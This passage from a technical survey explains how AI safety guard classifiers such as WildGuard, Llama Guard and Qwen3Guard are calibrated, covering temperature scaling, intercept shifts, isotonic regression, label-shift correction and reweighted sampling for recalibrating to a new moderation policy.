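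ECE can also vary widely within one benchmark. Liu and colleagues measured WildGuard's ECE separately for each of ten chatbots whose responses to jailbreak attempts were in the same set. It ranged from 9.2% for Qwen's responses to 37.3% for Koala's. Each chatbot had only 33 to 69 responses, so the estimates are noisy. Still, a difference this large between benchmarks is not enough to show that their labelling standards differ.

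Newer models have the same difficulty with OpenAI Moderation. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an ECE of 26.9% there for the largest Qwen3Guard model in strict mode, compared with 7.1% for Llama Guard 3. The two models rank the prompts about equally well, with AUPRC of 86.2 and 87.3, so Qwen3Guard's problem seems to be the values of its scores rather than their order. The study didn't test loose mode, which might have fitted these labels better.

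The same work introduces LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text. Its average ECE of 8.8% was the lowest of the 13 models tested, but its ECE on OpenAI Moderation was 16.0%, its highest across the seven datasets. WildGuard's ECE on that benchmark was 20.6% in this study and 33.8% in the earlier one, so figures from different studies aren't directly comparable.

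Cutoffs can transfer just as badly as probabilities. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) tested a Polish safety classifier on four public benchmarks without changing its cutoffs. The classifier flagged between 11% and 86% of the items the benchmarks counted as acceptable, but only 5.5% of ordinary safe text. The 86% came from BAN-PL, where the acceptable items are social media posts that moderators had not banned, many full of profanity. A rival classifier flagged 23% of those posts. The paper attributes the gap to the difference between detecting harmful language and predicting moderators' decisions, which is a difference in definition as well as strictness.

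They also ran the smallest Qwen3Guard model on BAN-PL. It flagged 7.8% of the acceptable posts when "controversial" counted as safe and 46.8% when it counted as unsafe.

### Temperature scaling and intercepts

Several methods adjust a classifier's scores after training. They are easiest to compare using the log odds of a score, z = log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at a score of 0.5. Temperature scaling divides z by one number T, and a fuller version multiplies z by a slope a and adds an intercept b:

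- temperature scaling: p′ = σ(z / T)
- slope and intercept: p′ = σ(az + b).

Dividing a classifier's logits by a temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. No score crosses 0.5, because the division doesn't change a logit's sign. If the decision cutoff is 0.5, all verdicts therefore stay the same. Adding an intercept to the logits can change verdicts, because it changes which original score maps to 0.5.

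If the operator wants the strict standard in the three-source mixture with fairly consistent annotators (a = 4 in the earlier notation), the best temperature for FlexBench's mix of items is about 1.28. A slope of 1.57 and an intercept of 2.67 work much better.

| Severity | Pooled score | Correct under strict | After temperature scaling | After slope and intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
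| Low | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Moderate | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| High | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Extreme | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even a very high temperature would raise the scores of low-severity items only to 0.5. The intercept moves the boundary to an original score of about 0.15, so the system flags these items.

Experimental results match the algebra. Hu fitted a temperature for each of six general language models, which reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B therefore still flagged 85% of benign content. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), temperature scaling roughly halved the ECE of two prompt-injection detectors, from 1.1% to 0.5%, but their false-alarm rate on difficult benign inputs stayed the same.

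Temperature scaling can't fully correct a model that is confidently wrong about most items of some kind, because it can't lower the model's confidence below 0.5. This may be why it helped ShieldGemma, Google's family of guard models, less in *Guarding the Meaning* (2025). The models' ECE started above 48% and fell by only 20 to 34% of its starting value, even though the fitted temperature had reached the maximum allowed.

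Liu and colleagues' results show how an intercept can affect the Aegis pair. Along with temperature scaling, they tried contextual calibration, which divides the model's probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" by those it gives when the input is a single space, then rescales them. This subtracts a constant from every z, which is the same as adding an intercept.

The defensive model gives the blank input a 71% chance of being unsafe, so the correction raises its decision boundary to an original score of 0.71. This cut the model's ECE on OpenAI Moderation from 30.2% to 15.6%, while temperature scaling left it at 30.1%. On the stricter Aegis benchmark, the same shift in the intercept raised ECE from 16.4% to 22.0%, as the limit for two standards would suggest.

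After the correction, the defensive model's ECE was within 2.3 percentage points of the unmodified permissive model's on all eleven benchmarks in the comparison. This suggests that changing the "Needs Caution" labels mostly shifted the model's intercept, which is also consistent with the two models' nearly equal AUPRC.

An intercept estimated from a blank input may be poor, however, because the input contains no information about the operator's policy. WildGuard gives a blank input a 99.5% chance of being safe. Correcting for this pushed its other scores so far towards "unsafe" that its ECE on OpenAI Moderation rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. An operator should estimate the intercept from items labelled under the intended policy.

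### Isotonic regression and the limits of rescaling

Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls as the score rises. It sorts the labelled items by score. Wherever a higher-scoring group has a smaller share of unsafe items than the group below it, the method merges the two and gives every item in them the combined share of unsafe items as its new score. If five items, from lowest to highest score, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means unsafe, their new scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

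This flexibility helps when the correct curve has steps or bends that a slope and intercept can't follow. But with a small sample, a few unusual labels can create a step, so a slope and intercept are usually safer for a few hundred items.

A calibration curve fitted to one kind of data may not help with another. Górski and colleagues fitted isotonic regression and Platt scaling, which uses a slope and intercept, to validation data from the same sources as their training data. On a set of adversarial Polish prompts, an early version of their classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.18 without adjustment and 0.22 with either method. Choosing cutoffs on the adversarial prompts themselves raised it to 0.60, but that figure is optimistic because the researchers tested on the same prompts.

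Rescaling also requires scores that vary. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guard models for text and images, one that reasons before it answers and one that gives only a label. The reasoning model's scores were 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases, and with false alarms capped at 1%, it kept about a tenth of its recall. The label-only model's scores varied more, and rescaling them with a single temperature reduced its ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%.

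None of these methods can repair a ranking that source cues have distorted. In the earlier example of forum and chatbot styles, the operator wanted to flag moderate items and pass low ones. If the four groups are equally common, isotonic regression fitted to both styles together gives the following result.

| Item | Original score | Correct score | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, chatbot style | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
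| Moderate, chatbot style | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Low, forum style | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Moderate, forum style | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The new scores have an ECE of zero, since half the items scored 0.5 are unsafe, but the scores don't show which half. Fitting a separate curve for each style would give every item its correct score.

### Why label-shift correction doesn't fit

Label-shift correction is meant for deployments where unsafe items are more or less common than they were in training. It assumes that p(x | y), the mix of texts within the safe and unsafe classes, stays the same while the share of unsafe items changes from π to π′. The correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" for every item by

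[π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

A new policy breaks this assumption. The users and their messages may stay the same, but p(y | x), the probability that a given text counts as unsafe, changes, and so do the contents of the classes. With consistent labels and FlexBench's mix of items, none of the unsafe items are low-severity under the moderate standard, but a quarter are under the strict one.

Methods that estimate π′ from unlabelled messages can't detect a change of standard, because the messages haven't changed. Even knowing the new share of unsafe labels wouldn't help much. If annotators are fairly consistent, moving from the moderate standard to the strict one raises that share from about 38% to 54%, which roughly doubles the odds. For a classifier calibrated under the moderate standard, the correction raises the score of low-severity items from 0.12 to only 0.21, while the correct score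 under the strict standard is 0.88.

An operator needs labels to tell whether a high average score means that the model is too strict or that the messages really are harmful. Batch calibration uses no labels. It treats a model's average prediction over a batch of items as bias and removes it. When Liu and colleagues tested it on SimpleSafetyTests, where all 100 prompts are harmful, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 4.4% to 25.2%.

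### Recalibrating for a new deployment

Before the classifier blocks anything, the operator can run it on real traffic and record its scores. People can then label a sample of that traffic under the intended policy, without seeing the scores. The sample should include ordinary safe messages. When Górski and colleagues chose cutoffs using prompts that were 97% crime-related and included no safe text, the system flagged every safe text they gave it. Refitting on balanced data reduced the share of safe texts flagged to 5.5%, but macro-F1 on the adversarial prompts fell from 0.70 to 0.50.

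A random sample contains few items that help to locate the boundary. If 10% of messages are in the borderline band, a random sample of 200 includes only about 20 of them. The other 180 are mostly clear cases, such as safe cake recipes and unsafe break-in plans. If half the borderline messages are unsafe under the new policy, an estimate of that share from 20 labels has a standard error of 11 percentage points. With 100 borderline labels, the standard error falls to 5 points.

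The operator can therefore label 100 borderline messages and 100 others. To find borderline candidates, they can look for messages that have intermediate scores or on which a strict and a lenient model disagree. They should draw the other 100 at random from the remaining messages, because source cues may have pushed the scores of some borderline messages outside the intermediate range.

This sample overrepresents borderline messages, so the operator has to reweight it. Each message's weight is its group's share of the traffic divided by that group's share of the sample.

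| Group | Share of traffic | Share of sample | Weight | Unsafe labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 60 of 100 |
| Other | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 5 of 100 |

In this example, 32.5% of the sample is unsafe, but the weighted estimate for the traffic is 10.5%. The operator should use the same weights when fitting the calibration curve and estimating error rates.

The decision cutoff should reflect the cost of each kind of mistake. If the scores are calibrated under the intended policy, flagging an item costs less on average whenever

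p ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 0.2. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) credits Elkan's 2001 work for choosing cutoffs by the relative severity of the two errors. By contrast, FlexGuard's tuned cutoffs maximise F1, which doesn't depend on how bad each error is for the operator.

If the scores aren't calibrated, the operator can compare candidate cutoffs directly on the weighted sample. Hu gives a formula for the cost per item, in units of one false alarm:

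cost = (1 − π) · false-alarm rate + π · λ · miss rate,

where π is the share of harmful items and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. The formula can also compare models. In Hu's tests, Llama Guard 3 had a false-alarm rate of 4.8% and a miss rate of 34.5%, against 13.1% and 10.9% for WildGuard. If those rates held in deployment and 2% of messages were harmful, WildGuard would be the cheaper choice only if a miss cost more than about 17 times as much as a false alarm. If 20% were harmful, the figure would be about 1.4.

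A cutoff also determines how much work goes to human reviewers, which can change sharply in a new setting. *UniGuard* tests a guard model that decided only the cases it was confident about and passed on the rest. The researchers chose a confidence threshold at which the model decided at least 80% of cases in the development data. Without their calibration training, it decided only 34 to 42% of cases on three unfamiliar benchmarks.

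The operator should then check false alarms and misses separately for each important topic, format and writing style. Dividing 100 borderline labels among four types of content leaves 25 for each, with a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, so this check can detect only large differences. If one type's error rates differ clearly from the others, the operator can label more of it and give it its own intercept or cutoff. Items not used to choose the cutoff give a fairer estimate of the final error rates.

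*ClinGuard* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for software that checks clinical actions. The software first records its verdicts without acting on them. Clinicians who didn't write the rules then review a sample with extra cases near the cutoff, and the person responsible weighs missed cases against the burden of alerts. *ClinGuard* suggests a few hundred cases for each clinical pathway and hospital unit as a working minimum, but says this isn't a validated sample size.

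*ClinGuard* also requires recalibration whenever the policy or model changes. With a new model, the operator has to rescore the examples but can keep their labels. If the policy changes, the scores remain valid but the examples need new labels, unless the annotators graded severity and only the cutoff has moved.
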